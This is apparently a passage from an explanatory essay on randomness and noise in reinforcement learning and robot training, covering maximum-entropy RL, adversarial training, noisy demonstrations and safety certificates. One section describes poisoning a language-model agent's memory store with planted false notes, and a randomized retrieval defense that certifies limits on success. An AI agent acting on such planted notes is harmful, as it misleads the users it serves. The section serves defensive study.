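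| 0.01% | 0.33% | 4.3% |

Small risks grow by a large factor, so this kind of certificate needs many tests. If the robot never falls in 10,000 test episodes, the upper bound on p is 0.03%, and at B = σ the certificate allows falls in up to 0.75% of episodes. Over 100 episodes, with a new attack on each, the chance of at least one fall could be as high as 53%.

The tests must also resemble the conditions of use, since a robot can have a low average fall rate across many buildings and still fall every time in one of them. A robot that never moves would have a perfect safety record, so the operator should also certify the chance of completing the trip. The operator can use the same test episodes for both.

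### Poisoned memory in language-model agents

Some language-model agents store notes from earlier conversations and look up the relevant ones when a new question arrives. An attacker can plant a false note that misleads the agent weeks later. In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) certifies a limit on how often this attack succeeds. A cryptographic signature on every genuine note keeps out anything written to the store from outside. Signatures don't stop an attacker who is an ordinary user, because the agent signs that user's notes too. Sharma therefore adds randomness.

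For each question, the system finds the 20 most relevant notes and draws 5 of them at random. It does this five times, and the model writes an answer from each draw. A second model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label. If one of the 20 notes is false, each draw has a 25% chance of including it. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is 10.4%, which is the certified limit on the chance of returning a malicious answer. The proof assumes that every draw with the false note produces a malicious answer. It also requires a rule that malicious answers never win ties, because two malicious answers can tie with two of another kind.

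In 450 trials with one false note, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with at least 93% without the random draws. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. A rival defense compares the agent's answer with one that the model gives without its memory. The attack succeeded 3.8% of the time against it on the same test, but that defense has no certificate.

The limit applies to a single question, so the chance of at least one successful attack grows with the number of questions. The certificate also weakens as the attacker plants more notes, which is similar to an attacker's total budget growing over a long episode. The certified limit is 40.2% with two false notes among the 20 and 68.4% with three.

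For one or two false notes, a method with no random draws would give a stronger guarantee. The system could divide the 20 notes into five separate groups of four and write one answer from each group. Two false notes could then affect at most two of the five answers, so with the same rule for ties the attack would never succeed. Sharma objects to fixed groups because a persistent attacker can plant a note in every one. Three false notes in different groups would be enough for the attack to succeed, whereas random draws would still limit the attacker's chance of success to at most 68.4%.

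## Does learning to act randomly make an agent safer?

Policy smoothing adds noise to a trained agent's observations. Most reinforcement learning agents also take some random actions while they learn, because an agent that always repeats its best known action never finds out whether another one is better. Random actions cause accidents during training, but they can also teach an agent to keep away from places where one wrong move does damage.

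The standard illustration is cliff walking, a small grid world in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent moves one cell at a time and has to get past a cliff. The shortest route runs along the edge, and safer routes take more steps. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the learning method SARSA finds a safer route, while another method, Q-learning, finds the one along the edge.

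Both methods keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for taking action a in state s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, b) over all actions b

SARSA: r + γ·Q(s′, a′)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will take the best action next, while SARSA uses a′, the action the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes a random step over the edge. These falls therefore lower SARSA's estimates for the whole route beside the cliff.

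Suppose the agent makes a random move on 10% of its steps, choosing evenly among four directions, and the edge route has eleven steps on which one of those directions leads over the cliff. Each of those steps has a 2.5% chance of causing a fall, so the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.975¹¹, or about 24%. One row farther back, the agent falls only if it randomly moves toward the cliff twice before recovering, which happens on about 0.7% of crossings. If the agent loses 1 point per step and 100 per fall, the edge route loses an average of about 24 points to falls, while the detour loses 2 points to extra steps.

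SARSA's route is therefore better for an agent that keeps exploring. If the agent stops making random moves after training, and nothing else pushes it off course, the edge route is safe and scores 2 points higher.

The agent can learn caution from slips it doesn't cause. If the floor were slippery on 10% of training steps, Q-learning would also learn to stay back, because the slips would be part of the environment rather than the agent's own random actions. A designer who knows how slippery the real floor is can build that into a simulator. Random exploration can substitute for this knowledge, but the agent's caution then depends on how much it explored, which may have little to do with how slippery the real floor is.

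### Rewarding randomness directly

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning makes randomness part of the goal. The agent maximizes

E[ Σ γᵗ·(r(s, a) + α·H(π(· | s))) ]

where the sum runs over the time steps t. H is the entropy of the policy in the current state, a measure of how unpredictable the next action is. It is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and ln 4, or 1.39, if it chooses evenly among four actions. The entropy weight α sets how many points of reward one unit of entropy is worth.

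The best policy for this goal picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q now includes future entropy. If two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1, the agent picks the better one 99.3% of the time when α is 0.2, 73% when α is 1, and 55% when α is 5.

Learned randomness varies from place to place, unlike a fixed 10% of random moves. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained an agent with this kind of randomness to cross a map with penalty zones near the start. It moved precisely past the zones and more freely afterwards, so it often got around a new obstacle that appeared in the second half. An ordinary agent always hit the obstacle. Adding a fixed level of Gaussian noise to all of the ordinary agent's actions got it past the obstacle too, but also sent it into the penalty zones.

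### Which disturbances the proof covers

Eysenbach and Levine proved that a maximum-entropy agent is also preparing for certain kinds of interference. The first part of the proof concerns changes to the rewards. An adversary who knows the policy, but not the next random draw, replaces the rewards r with new rewards r̃, subject to a budget ε. For a single choice, the limit can be written as

ln Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε

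and the lowest average reward that the adversary can force works out as

E[r] + H(π) − ε

The budget is a constant, so the policy with the best worst case is the maximum-entropy policy with α = 1.

With the same two actions, worth 2 and 1, an adversary with a budget of ln 2 (0.69) can cut one reward only by raising the other. If the agent always takes the better action, raising the unused action's reward doesn't help the agent, so the adversary can cut the other reward from 2 to almost 1.31. If the agent takes the better action 73% of the time, it benefits from a rise in either reward, and the adversary's best option is to make both actions worth 1.62. Compared with the agent that always takes the better action, the random agent earns 0.27 less without an adversary and 0.31 more with one.

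The second part of the proof covers an adversary that changes the probabilities of the next state. A change counts as large if it makes a previously likely next state rare. The budget limits the average change over an episode, so the adversary can concentrate the changes in a few states or spread them over many. For tasks with a finite list of actions, the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode, so more random policies have wider guarantees. In a one-dimensional example, the covered disturbances include a constant push, whose permitted size grows roughly with the square root of the budget.

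To be robust for a reward r, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward, made up of the logarithm of r and a bonus for actions with unpredictable results. The logarithm makes a drop from 1 to 0.1 as bad as a drop from 10 to 1, so the agent learns to avoid very low rewards. Computing the bonus requires a model of the world, unless the world is equally unpredictable everywhere. Agents normally train on r itself, which guarantees robustness for a different reward. Eysenbach and Levine add that robustness requires a fairly large α.

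Their measure of change also becomes infinite when a previously possible movement becomes impossible. The proof therefore doesn't cover a solid new wall across the agent's path, although the experiments include one. A simulated robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put a barrier in the way. The ordinary agent always used the same route and almost always hit the barrier. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes, some of which still worked. In another task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program looked for the most damaging way to move the hole. Both agents coped with small shifts. Only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded beyond that.

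Using many routes improves the average more than it improves a long run of attempts, as with the noisy delivery robot in the ten buildings. The proof is also about the average reward of an agent that keeps choosing at random. In practice, many papers train a random policy but then evaluate its deterministic version, as *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) points out.

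### Why entropy keeps an agent away from the edge

Massiani and colleagues studied what that deterministic version, the mode, has learned. They explain that if an agent never takes an unsafe action, its entropy in any state is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions there. States with few safe actions therefore allow less entropy, and a maximum-entropy agent scores lower when it visits them.

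The study demonstrated this on a small version of cliff walking, with three cliff cells in the middle of the bottom row and the target along the right-hand side. A fence removes the action of stepping off, so cells beside the cliff have three actions instead of four. This lowers their maximum entropy from 1.39 to 1.10. At α = 4, one of the settings in the study, this difference is worth up to 1.15 points per step, slightly more than the 1-point penalty for each step.

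The effect spreads outwards from the fence and weakens with distance. An agent that rarely steps into the fenced cells chooses less evenly among its actions in the neighbouring cells, so those cells also offer less entropy. As α rose, the most likely route moved farther from the cliff and became longer. When entropy was the only goal, an agent that started on the left headed for the top-left corner and never reached the target.

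Massiani and colleagues proved that raising α never lowers the total entropy of the best safe policy. Their evidence that higher entropy makes the mode safer under disturbances comes from experiments, not a proof. A policy can have higher entropy without being safer, because entropy depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose a robot could also switch on a lamp or sound a horn, both harmless, but only beside the cliff. It would then have five safe actions there, with a maximum entropy of 1.61, and the entropy reward would favour moving towards the edge.

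### A penalty in place of the fence

Real environments rarely block unsafe actions, and an agent that is still learning doesn't know which actions are safe. Designers usually subtract a penalty p from the agent's reward each time it fails. Some finite penalty is enough to make the best policy completely safe, unless the agent also receives an entropy reward. In that case no finite penalty is enough, because the formula exp(Q/α) gives every action some probability, however bad.

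Massiani and colleagues proved an approximate guarantee for deterministic environments with finitely many states and actions. For any small probability δ, if the penalty for failure is large enough, the best policy takes each action that makes failure unavoidable with probability at most δ. Its other choices come as close as desired to the policy that would be best if those actions were forbidden. If δ is small enough, an agent that always takes the policy's most likely action never takes one that makes failure unavoidable.

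The proof shows that the policy's most likely action is safe, but sampling actions from the policy still carries some risk. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second, and each decision near a staircase has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal fall. If it stays near the staircase, it will fall after about 17 minutes on average. This is one reason to remove the randomness after training.

The penalty also has to grow with α. If a fatal action is worth 10 points less than the one safe alternative, the agent takes it 0.005% of the time at α = 1, 0.7% at α = 2, and 12% at α = 5. To keep the risk constant, the gap has to grow in proportion to α. In the unfenced cliff test, an agent that fell stayed at the bottom, where it lost no reward for further steps and still earned entropy reward by choosing freely among four useless actions. Without a penalty, the bottom was therefore as rewarding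 as the target. Ending the episode at the fall stops the entropy reward, and losing that reward acts as an extra penalty that grows with α.

A delay between a mistake and its consequence raises the required penalty further. With γ = 0.95, a failure 50 steps after the fatal action counts for 7.7% of its nominal penalty, so the penalty has to be 13 times as large. But very large penalties can make neural network training unstable.

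### The pendulum and the hopper

Massiani and colleagues then trained neural networks on two simulated machines using soft actor-critic (SAC), the best-known maximum-entropy method, with 25 training runs for each of ten settings of α. The only noise in training was the agent's own random choice of actions. For testing, they took the mode of each policy and added uniform noise to every action.

The first machine was a pendulum that started upright. Its reward rose as it leaned closer to 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. It failed if it reached 90 degrees, with a penalty of 90. The second was a one-legged hopper that earned points for staying upright and moving forward. The penalty for losing its posture was 500 in the main text but 300 in the list of settings. The table shows the average share of test episodes without a failure. Noise of ±2 on the pendulum and ±1 on the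 hopper is as large as the machine's strongest action.

| Entropy weight α | Pendulum, noise ±1 | Pendulum, noise ±2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise ±0.5 | Hopper, noise ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Up to a point, training with more entropy made the mode much more resistant to noise that the agent had never encountered. At α = 1, the hopper failed more often without noise than at α = 0.5 or 0.8. The hopper's results also varied widely between training runs.

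The agents earned less reward as a result. At higher α, the pendulum stood closer to upright and the hopper moved more slowly. Some hoppers stood still, collecting only the reward for staying upright. Massiani and colleagues call this arguably the most robust behaviour, but these hoppers are safer because they don't hop, and the success rates in the table don't distinguish them from hoppers that move more steadily.

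The study also doesn't compare the entropy reward with a noise-free way of making the agent careful. A designer could reward the pendulum for leaning to 20 degrees instead of 40, or count 60 degrees as a failure during training. Either change might produce the same upright posture without an entropy reward. The entropy reward would still have an advantage when the designer doesn't know how far the machine can safely go, because the agent finds the states with few safe actions by itself.

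### When the only good path is narrow

Maximizing entropy steers an agent away from any state with few good actions, even one it must pass through to succeed. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a two-move game in which each move is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first move leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second move between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point and anything else loses 20. In the bad state, every move loses 1.

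The best plan is to enter the good state and play 0, which always earns 1 point. But at α = 1 the good state is worth about 1 + ln 0.2, or −0.6, because the range of good moves is only 0.2 wide. The bad state is worth about −1 + ln 2, or −0.3, because the agent can move freely over a range 2 wide. SAC therefore learned to enter the bad state. Removing the randomness afterwards wouldn't help, because the policy's most likely move also enters the bad state and loses a point every time. PPO, a common method that Zhang and colleagues used without an entropy goal, learned the right move. The good state would be worth more than the bad one at any α below about 0.86.

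Zhang and colleagues generalized the trap. For any task and any chosen state, they can insert extra steps after that state so that the best maximum-entropy policy there becomes whatever they like, including the worst possible one, while the truly best policy stays the same. More training doesn't help, because the trap changes which policy the method converges to. The theorem shows that such traps can exist, but not that they are common. The researchers also found a practical case in which a simulated four-rotor drone had to follow a path. SAC learned the task under simplified physics but always failed under realistic physics, while PPO could succeed from the same starting point.

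This same effect kept the agent away from the cliff. It makes an agent safer when the agent can avoid narrow places, but less safe when the only safe route is narrow. Suppose a delivery robot's only safe way down is a narrow ramp beside a wide staircase. With a large α, a guaranteed fall down the stairs could score higher than a careful descent of the ramp. Massiani and colleagues advise against gradually lowering α during training if robustness matters, but on a task like this a large α would be the problem.

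### Falls caused by the random actions themselves

The pendulum and hopper tests counted failures after training. On a real robot, falls during training also do damage, and noisier actions cause more of them. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained simulated walking robots alongside a rescue controller, which took over whenever a robot left a safe region. In one experiment, they retrained HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, with Gaussian noise added to every action.

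| Noise level σ | Falls during training (mean ± standard deviation) | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 ± 211 | 4,609 |
| 0.05 | 182 ± 267 | 4,212 |
| 0.10 | 388 ± 329 | 2,813 |
| 0.20 | 1,659 ± 1,807 | 1,863 |

The difference between the first two rows is far smaller than the spread between runs, so it could be due to chance. At the highest noise level, there were on average ten times as many falls as without added noise, and the reward was 60% lower. The rescue controller probably caused some of the extra falls, because the noise also disturbed its actions. Daneshmand and colleagues note that the strongest noise was comparable in size to the controller's corrections.

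These figures don't contradict the pendulum results, because an agent may fall more often while it practises under noise and less often afterwards. This experiment didn't test the trained agents under the same level of noise. The extra falls only use up computing time in a simulator, but for a robot that learns on real stairs, practising under noise would be worthwhile only if the later benefit outweighed the harm from those falls.

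In another test by Daneshmand and colleagues, after some training runs, the runner barely moved and so hardly ever fell. The researchers judged those runs by reward instead of falls.

### Practising against the worst action

A designer can also prepare an agent for disturbed actions without rewarding randomness, by training it against an opponent. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two forms of this. In the first, an adversary takes over with probability q at each step and chooses the most damaging action, which resembles a sudden push. In the second, the adversary always has some influence, and the executed action is

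(1 − q)·a + q·b

where a is the agent's choice and b the adversary's. This resembles a constant force, such as the extra weight of a heavy parcel.

An adversary is much more dangerous than random exploration. On the eleven-step route beside the cliff, random moves on 10% of steps cause a fall on 24% of crossings. An adversary that takes over on 10% of steps always pushes the agent towards the drop, and causes a fall on 69% of crossings. One row farther back, the adversary still causes a fall on about 11% of crossings, compared with 0.7% for random moves. An agent that trains against the adversary therefore has reason to stay farther from the edge than SARSA does.

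Tessler and colleagues proved that the first form of training always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so the agent can learn caution from the adversary's interruptions and then act without randomness. The second form has no such guarantee, because in some tasks an adversary can exploit any predictable choice.

Tests of this method have given conflicting results. Tessler and colleagues found that it improved performance even without disturbances. Eysenbach and Levine used the same benchmark tasks, in which the robot's mass differs between training and testing, and found that maximum-entropy training with a large α did at least as well as this method and was simpler to run. A later comparison in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) was much less favourable to the 2019 method.

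Nie and colleagues do without a separate adversary. Their agent learns a second set of value estimates, which assume that the most damaging shift δ, up to a fixed size, will disturb every later action:

Q_adv(s, a) = r + γ·E[ min over δ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ]

Training then improves a weighted mix of the ordinary estimate and this pessimistic one. The researchers compared the method with ordinary training, training under random action noise, and the better of the two forms from 2019. The table gives the average total reward for two simulated walking robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2d. All the policies in the table are deterministic, and the worst-case attack is the strongest one in the study.

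| Training method | Ant, no disturbance | Ant, random noise | Ant, worst-case attack | Walker2d, no disturbance | Walker2d, random noise | Walker2d, worst-case attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,548 | 5,447 | 719 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 740 |
| Random action noise | 5,330 | 4,766 | 2,130 | 3,830 | 3,790 | 1,064 |
| Tessler and colleagues | 705 | 439 | 56 | 2,616 | 2,571 | 1,070 |
| Nie and colleagues | 6,228 | 5,793 | 2,853 | 4,725 | 4,713 | 1,172 |

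Training under random noise tripled Ant's reward under the worst-case attack but lowered its reward under random noise itself. The effect also depended on the learning method. When Nie and colleagues repeated the test on Walker2d with PPO, training under random noise reduced the reward under the worst-case attack from 1,319 to 899.

The new method had the highest average in every column, so on these tasks practising against the worst action worked better than practising against random ones. The strongest attack uses the same kind of pessimistic estimate as the new method, although the researchers fitted a fresh estimate to each policy before attacking it. Even the best Walker2d agent lost three-quarters of its reward under that attack. The figures measure reward rather than falls, and a walking robot can also lose reward by slowing down.

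## Should noise used in training be kept after training?

Maximum-entropy agents learn with random actions, and developers often remove the randomness afterwards. Developers face the same choice whenever they train a network with noise, whether on its inputs or inside its neurons. Removing the noise is safe if it only helped produce a better network during training, but it causes new errors if the finished network relies on the noise.

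### Noise as a penalty on sensitivity

A large network can fit every training example exactly and still respond erratically to inputs that lie between them. Adding fresh noise to each input during training makes such a fit harder. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) analyzes the effect of small input noise.

Take a network with one input x, output y(x) and target t. Let the noise ξ have a mean of zero and a variance of σ². If the noise is small,

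y(x + ξ) ≈ y + ξ·y′ + ½ξ²·y″

where y′ is the slope of the network's response and y″ its curvature. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise gives

E[(y(x + ξ) − t)²] ≈ (y − t)² + σ²·y′² + σ²·(y − t)·y″

In a well-trained network, the last term is close to zero because the output is close to the average target for each input, so the errors y − t cancel out. That leaves the ordinary error plus σ²·y′², which penalizes steep responses. With σ = 0.1, a slope of 3 adds 0.09 to the loss and a slope of 0.5 adds 0.0025.

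A developer can therefore add the penalty directly and train without noise, which Bishop recommends as a practical alternative. On this view, the noise has no use after training. Keeping it would add about σ²·y′² to the finished network's average squared error.

Removing the noise after training doesn't undo all of its effects, however. Suppose the right output is always half the input, the inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the network fits a straight line, trained with input noise of σ = 0.5. It learns a slope of 0.4 instead of 0.5. Its mean squared error is 0.05 with the noise and 0.01 without it, so removing the noise helps, but a line trained without noise would have no error.

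### Networks that depend on their training noise

Eckstein and Srinivasan found that some recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one time step to the next, get worse when the noise used in training is removed. They trained networks on tasks such as computing a sine, then tested them at different noise levels. The networks usually made the smallest errors at about their training noise level when the noise entered each neuron before its activation function, the nonlinear step that turns the neuron's total input into its output.

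One common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It creates the dependence in three steps:

1. Suppose a neuron's input averages 0 and has Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. ReLU keeps the upward swings and cuts off the downward ones, so the output averages about 0.04 instead of 0.
2. During training, the network adjusts its weights to cancel the extra 0.04.
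3. If someone then removes the noise, the extra 0.04 disappears but the correction stays, so the result is 0.04 too low. Doubling the noise makes it 0.04 too high.

This shift occurs only near zero, where ReLU bends. Far above zero, ReLU passes both upward and downward swings, so the average doesn't change. But training pushes neurons towards the bend, because cutting off the downward swings there reduces the output's variance to about a third of the noise's variance.

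If the noise enters after the activation function, the function can't clip it. A neuron near the bend where the function flattens then responds less to its inputs, including feedback that would correct a disturbance, without any reduction in noise. Networks trained this way worked best when the noise was removed after training.

The dependence also appeared in a navigation task. A network of 672 neurons steered a particle between the junctions of a maze and paused at each one, while random pushes knocked the particle off course. The network had trained with noise of σ ≈ 0.09 added before the activation function, and it steered most accurately at about that level. At other levels, most of the lost accuracy came from systematic error rather than random scatter, as the mechanism predicts.

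Performance peaks at a noise level above zero because training adjusted the whole network to one noise level, making any other level a poor fit. Eckstein and Srinivasan therefore call this overfitting to the training noise. Stochastic resonance produces a similar peak, but it helps only a system that is badly adjusted in some other way. Networks trained with very little noise worked best with none. In the sine task, networks trained with more noise made larger errors even when each ran at its best noise level, so the noise wasn't improving the computation.

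The maze network did need noise to learn, since training often became unstable with less of it. A developer could train such a network with noise and then correct the shift, for example by training briefly without noise at the end. The developer could also replace each activation function with its average response to the noise, a smooth curve that needs no random draws. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, already includes a correction of this kind, rescaling the neurons' outputs so that their average stays the same when none are switched off.

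### Noise that shows a learner how to recover

Noise can also enter the examples an agent learns from. In behaviour cloning, a robot learns to copy a supervisor's action in each situation. A skilled supervisor rarely gets into trouble, so the examples don't show how to get out of it. When the robot makes a small error, it reaches a situation that no example covers, makes a larger error, and drifts farther from the examples.

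*DART* (Laskey, Lee et al., 2017) added noise to the supervisor's commands during the demonstrations. If a person steers a robot along a narrow ramp while the program randomly nudges the wheels, the person keeps steering back to the middle, and the robot learns from those corrections. The program records the person's intended commands, so the robot doesn't learn to copy the nudges.

The noise should resemble the errors the robot will make. DART collects a few demonstrations, trains a first policy, and measures how that policy's actions differ from the supervisor's. It then matches the size and direction of the noise to those differences, and scales the noise up if the developer expects the robot to drift farther in use. If the robot could copy the supervisor perfectly, the noise would not help.

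Four people used the method to teach a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations, the first ten without noise. The robot succeeded in 49% of tests when none of the demonstrations had noise, 79% when the noise had three times the variance of the first policy's errors, and 72% when it had six times. The higher level may have been too hard for the people giving the demonstrations, although the seven-point gap could also be chance. The benefit came from the corrections in the demonstrations, so the robot didn't need noise when it worked alone.

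In simulated walking tasks, Laskey and colleagues (2017) found that untuned noise, equal in every direction, produced unsafe policies. However, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) found that simple noise of a fixed size worked reliably on a simulated humanoid, while DART sometimes did worse because it shaped the noise too aggressively. The untuned noise in the 2017 comparison had a standard deviation of 1, which may have been too much.

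Zhang and colleagues also explain when such noise is necessary. In some tasks, a robot that learns only from clean demonstrations has a total error that grows at least as fast as C^T over T steps, for some C above 1. With C = 1.1, a hundred steps multiply the error by about 13,800. If the machine is unstable without constant correction, as a balancing robot is, no learning method can rule out this growth from clean demonstrations alone, but a method that learns from noisy demonstrations can. If the machine settles down by itself, the policy can avoid this growth without noise by planning several actions at once and carrying them out before observing again.

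The theory assumes a supervisor whose actions depend only on the current situation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested noisy demonstrations with a scripted supervisor that also relied on past events. The noise improved success at some settings, but it could also hide what the supervisor was trying to do, and it didn't clearly reduce the need to carry out long sequences of actions without new observations. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trains a model of which observations and actions occur together in the demonstrations, then generates new pairs from it, which avoids choosing a noise distribution by hand.

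### Noise on actions and noise on observations

Many recent robot policies start from random numbers and turn them into an action in several steps. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) investigates which part of this process makes the policies successful, and reduces the process to two steps. The first step proposes an action based on the observation, and the second refines it. During training, the second step receives a noisy version of the correct action and learns to restore it. This noise affects only a draft action inside the program, not the robot's movement. After training, both steps run without noise.

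The researchers also tried adding noise to the observation in the first step. The table shows average success for three network designs on Tool-Hang, a simulated task that requires very precise positioning. Ordinary training used a single step and no noise.

| Network design | Ordinary training | Noise on the draft action | Noise on the draft action and the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-Transformer | 37% | 85% | 8% |
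| Sudeep-DiT | 25% | 72% | 0% |
| Chi-UNet | 59% | 71% | 0% |

Pan and colleagues attribute the failures to conflicting examples. If two positions a millimetre apart call for different movements, noise larger than that gives the network nearly the same input with two different correct answers. In Bishop's terms, precise work needs outputs that change sharply when the input changes slightly, and input noise penalizes such sharp changes.

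Noise on the draft action didn't help by itself either. In a separate comparison on the same task, a one-step policy trained with noise and a two-step policy trained without it each succeeded 54% of the time. A two-step policy trained with noise succeeded 80% of the time. The noise seems to prepare the second step for imperfect drafts from the first, much as noisy demonstrations prepare a robot for its own mistakes.

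Removing the noise after training barely lowered the success rate. A standard policy succeeded on 80% of Tool-Hang attempts when it started from random numbers and 78% when it always started from zero. On two easier tasks, success rates were the same either way. For each observation the researchers examined, the possible actions formed a single cluster, so starting from zero didn't produce an action halfway between two different plans.

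### When the world itself is noisy

A developer can't prevent gusts of wind or equipment faults, but can decide whether to include them in training. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) studied this choice in 60 variations of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. In the noisy versions, the game sometimes jumped to positions that the normal rules don't allow. Some agents trained in a noisy game and others in the normal one, then both groups played their test games in the noisy one. In many variations, the agents that had trained without noise scored higher.

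Whether agents did better after training with or without noise depended on what they had tried during training. Those trained without noise tended to do better if both groups had tried mostly the same actions in the same positions. MIT's *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions* (2025) suggests that the rules may be easier to learn without noise. Agents trained with noise tended to do better if the noisy game had led them into positions that the normal game never reached. The link was moderate, with rank correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong.

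In principle, enough practice in the noisy game should produce the best policy for it, so training in a different version of the game probably helps only when practice is limited. Bono and colleagues used small games and mostly simple agents that store a separate value for each action in each position. They leave open whether the effect extends to real environments and to agents that use large neural networks.

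In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on customer-service and booking tasks with two kinds of simulated noise. Users were vague, changed their minds or added irrelevant details, and software tools failed or returned incomplete, misleading or cluttered results. Training began without noise. Whenever the success rate with noise came within 5 percentage points of the rate without it, the training program made the noise harder and more frequent, but at least half of the attempts always had no noise.

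The table shows average success on food-delivery tasks for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise on every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Noise on some attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| Noise on some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

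Training with noise on every attempt gave worse results than training without noise, even in the noisy test. This resembles the indoor-training effect. Mixing clean and noisy attempts avoided the problem. Across two models and six kinds of task, the full method beat the same training without noise by 1.25 to 7 points in noisy tests and by 0.5 to 3 points in clean tests. The clean-test gains were small for any one task, but all 12 were positive. The teams behind the method and the noisy benchmark share members and group faults in similar ways, so the agents may cope less well with unfamiliar faults. The scores also measure completed tasks, not harmful actions.

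### What to measure before changing the noise

A developer who wants to switch noise off should first test the finished agent at several noise levels, including zero, the training level and a higher one. These tests need to cover the whole loop of observing and acting, because Pan and colleagues found that policies equally good at predicting actions in held-out demonstrations could have very different success rates.

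The developer should record the average result and the spread separately. Suppose a robot trained with noise stops on average 10 centimetres short of a staircase, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. It goes over the edge on 2.3% of attempts. Without the noise, the standard deviation drops to 1 centimetre, but the average stopping point moves to 3 centimetres past the edge, so the robot falls almost every time. The best remedy is to leave the noise off and move the aim back 13 centimetres, which restores the original average and means the robot practically never falls.

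The real machine may already supply some of the noise. If a policy works best with sensor noise of σ = 0.1 metres and the real sensor has noise of 0.06, the developer needs to add only 0.08, because the variances of independent noise sources add. Adding the full 0.1 would bring the total to 0.117. If the real sensor already has noise of 0.1, the developer should add none.

Before adopting noise in training, the developer should train agents with and without it and test both under clean and noisy conditions. The developer should also test a third agent that gets the suspected benefit another way, such as through a penalty on steep responses or extra demonstrations of recovery. If the agent trained with noise does better only under noise that the developer added, removing that noise is the simpler solution.

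Detecting a small difference between agents takes many tests. With 100 attempts per agent, success rates of 80% and 78% are indistinguishable, because the standard error of the difference is nearly 6 points. Measuring rare accidents takes far more attempts, and the developer should count them separately from completed tasks.

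## When is a random choice better than every fixed choice?

Once training ends, an agent no longer needs random actions to explore or to practise recovering from mistakes. There is a simple argument that it should then stop acting at random. Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes, one worth 8 points on average and the other 6. If it takes the better route with probability p, it earns 8p + 6(1 − p) on average, which is never more than 8. In general, if choice i has an expected value V(i) and the robot picks it with probability p(i), the mixture is worth

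Σ p(i)·V(i) ≤ max V(i)

because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. At least one fixed choice therefore does as well as the mixture. The values can themselves be averages over everything the designer is unsure about, such as traffic, so uncertainty alone is no reason to randomize.

The argument assumes that the value of a choice doesn't depend on how the robot arrives at it, and that the robot can carry out every fixed choice. It also assumes that the only aim is to maximize one average, and that someone can work out which choice is best. When one of these assumptions fails, a random choice can be better than every available fixed one.

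### Steps that are worse than random

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought the argument applied very widely. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, quotes his view that for every randomized method there seems to be a nonrandomized one that "delivers better performance but requires more thought". In a companion essay, *Worse Than Random* (2008), Yudkowsky explains that adding randomness often seems to help anyway because some step of the original method was doing worse than random.

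One example is a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A program that enters 0-0-0-0 over and over will probably never open it. A program that enters random combinations needs 160,000 tries on average, and has a 37% chance of still being locked out after that many. A program that tries every combination in order needs about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000. If the combination changed every second, all three programs would do equally well. Random guessing beats repetition only because the combination stays the same, and searching in order does better still because it never repeats a combination that has already failed.

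Yudkowsky's other main example is a network that sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones, then predicts blue with 90% probability because each card shifts its estimate too far. Mixing random cards into the training data can bring the prediction down to 70%. But if the cards come in a repeating pattern of seven blue and three red, the random cards may hide that pattern. Making each shift smaller fixes the error without adding random cards. The drop detector, whose threshold was set too high, had the same kind of fault.

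### When working out the best choice costs too much

Yudkowsky allows practical exceptions when using all the available knowledge would take more computation than it is worth. Computer scientists give these exceptions more weight. In the comments on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Scott Aaronson agreed that randomness never improves the average when the distribution of inputs is known. But the distribution is often unknown, and he gave an example in which randomness then helps.

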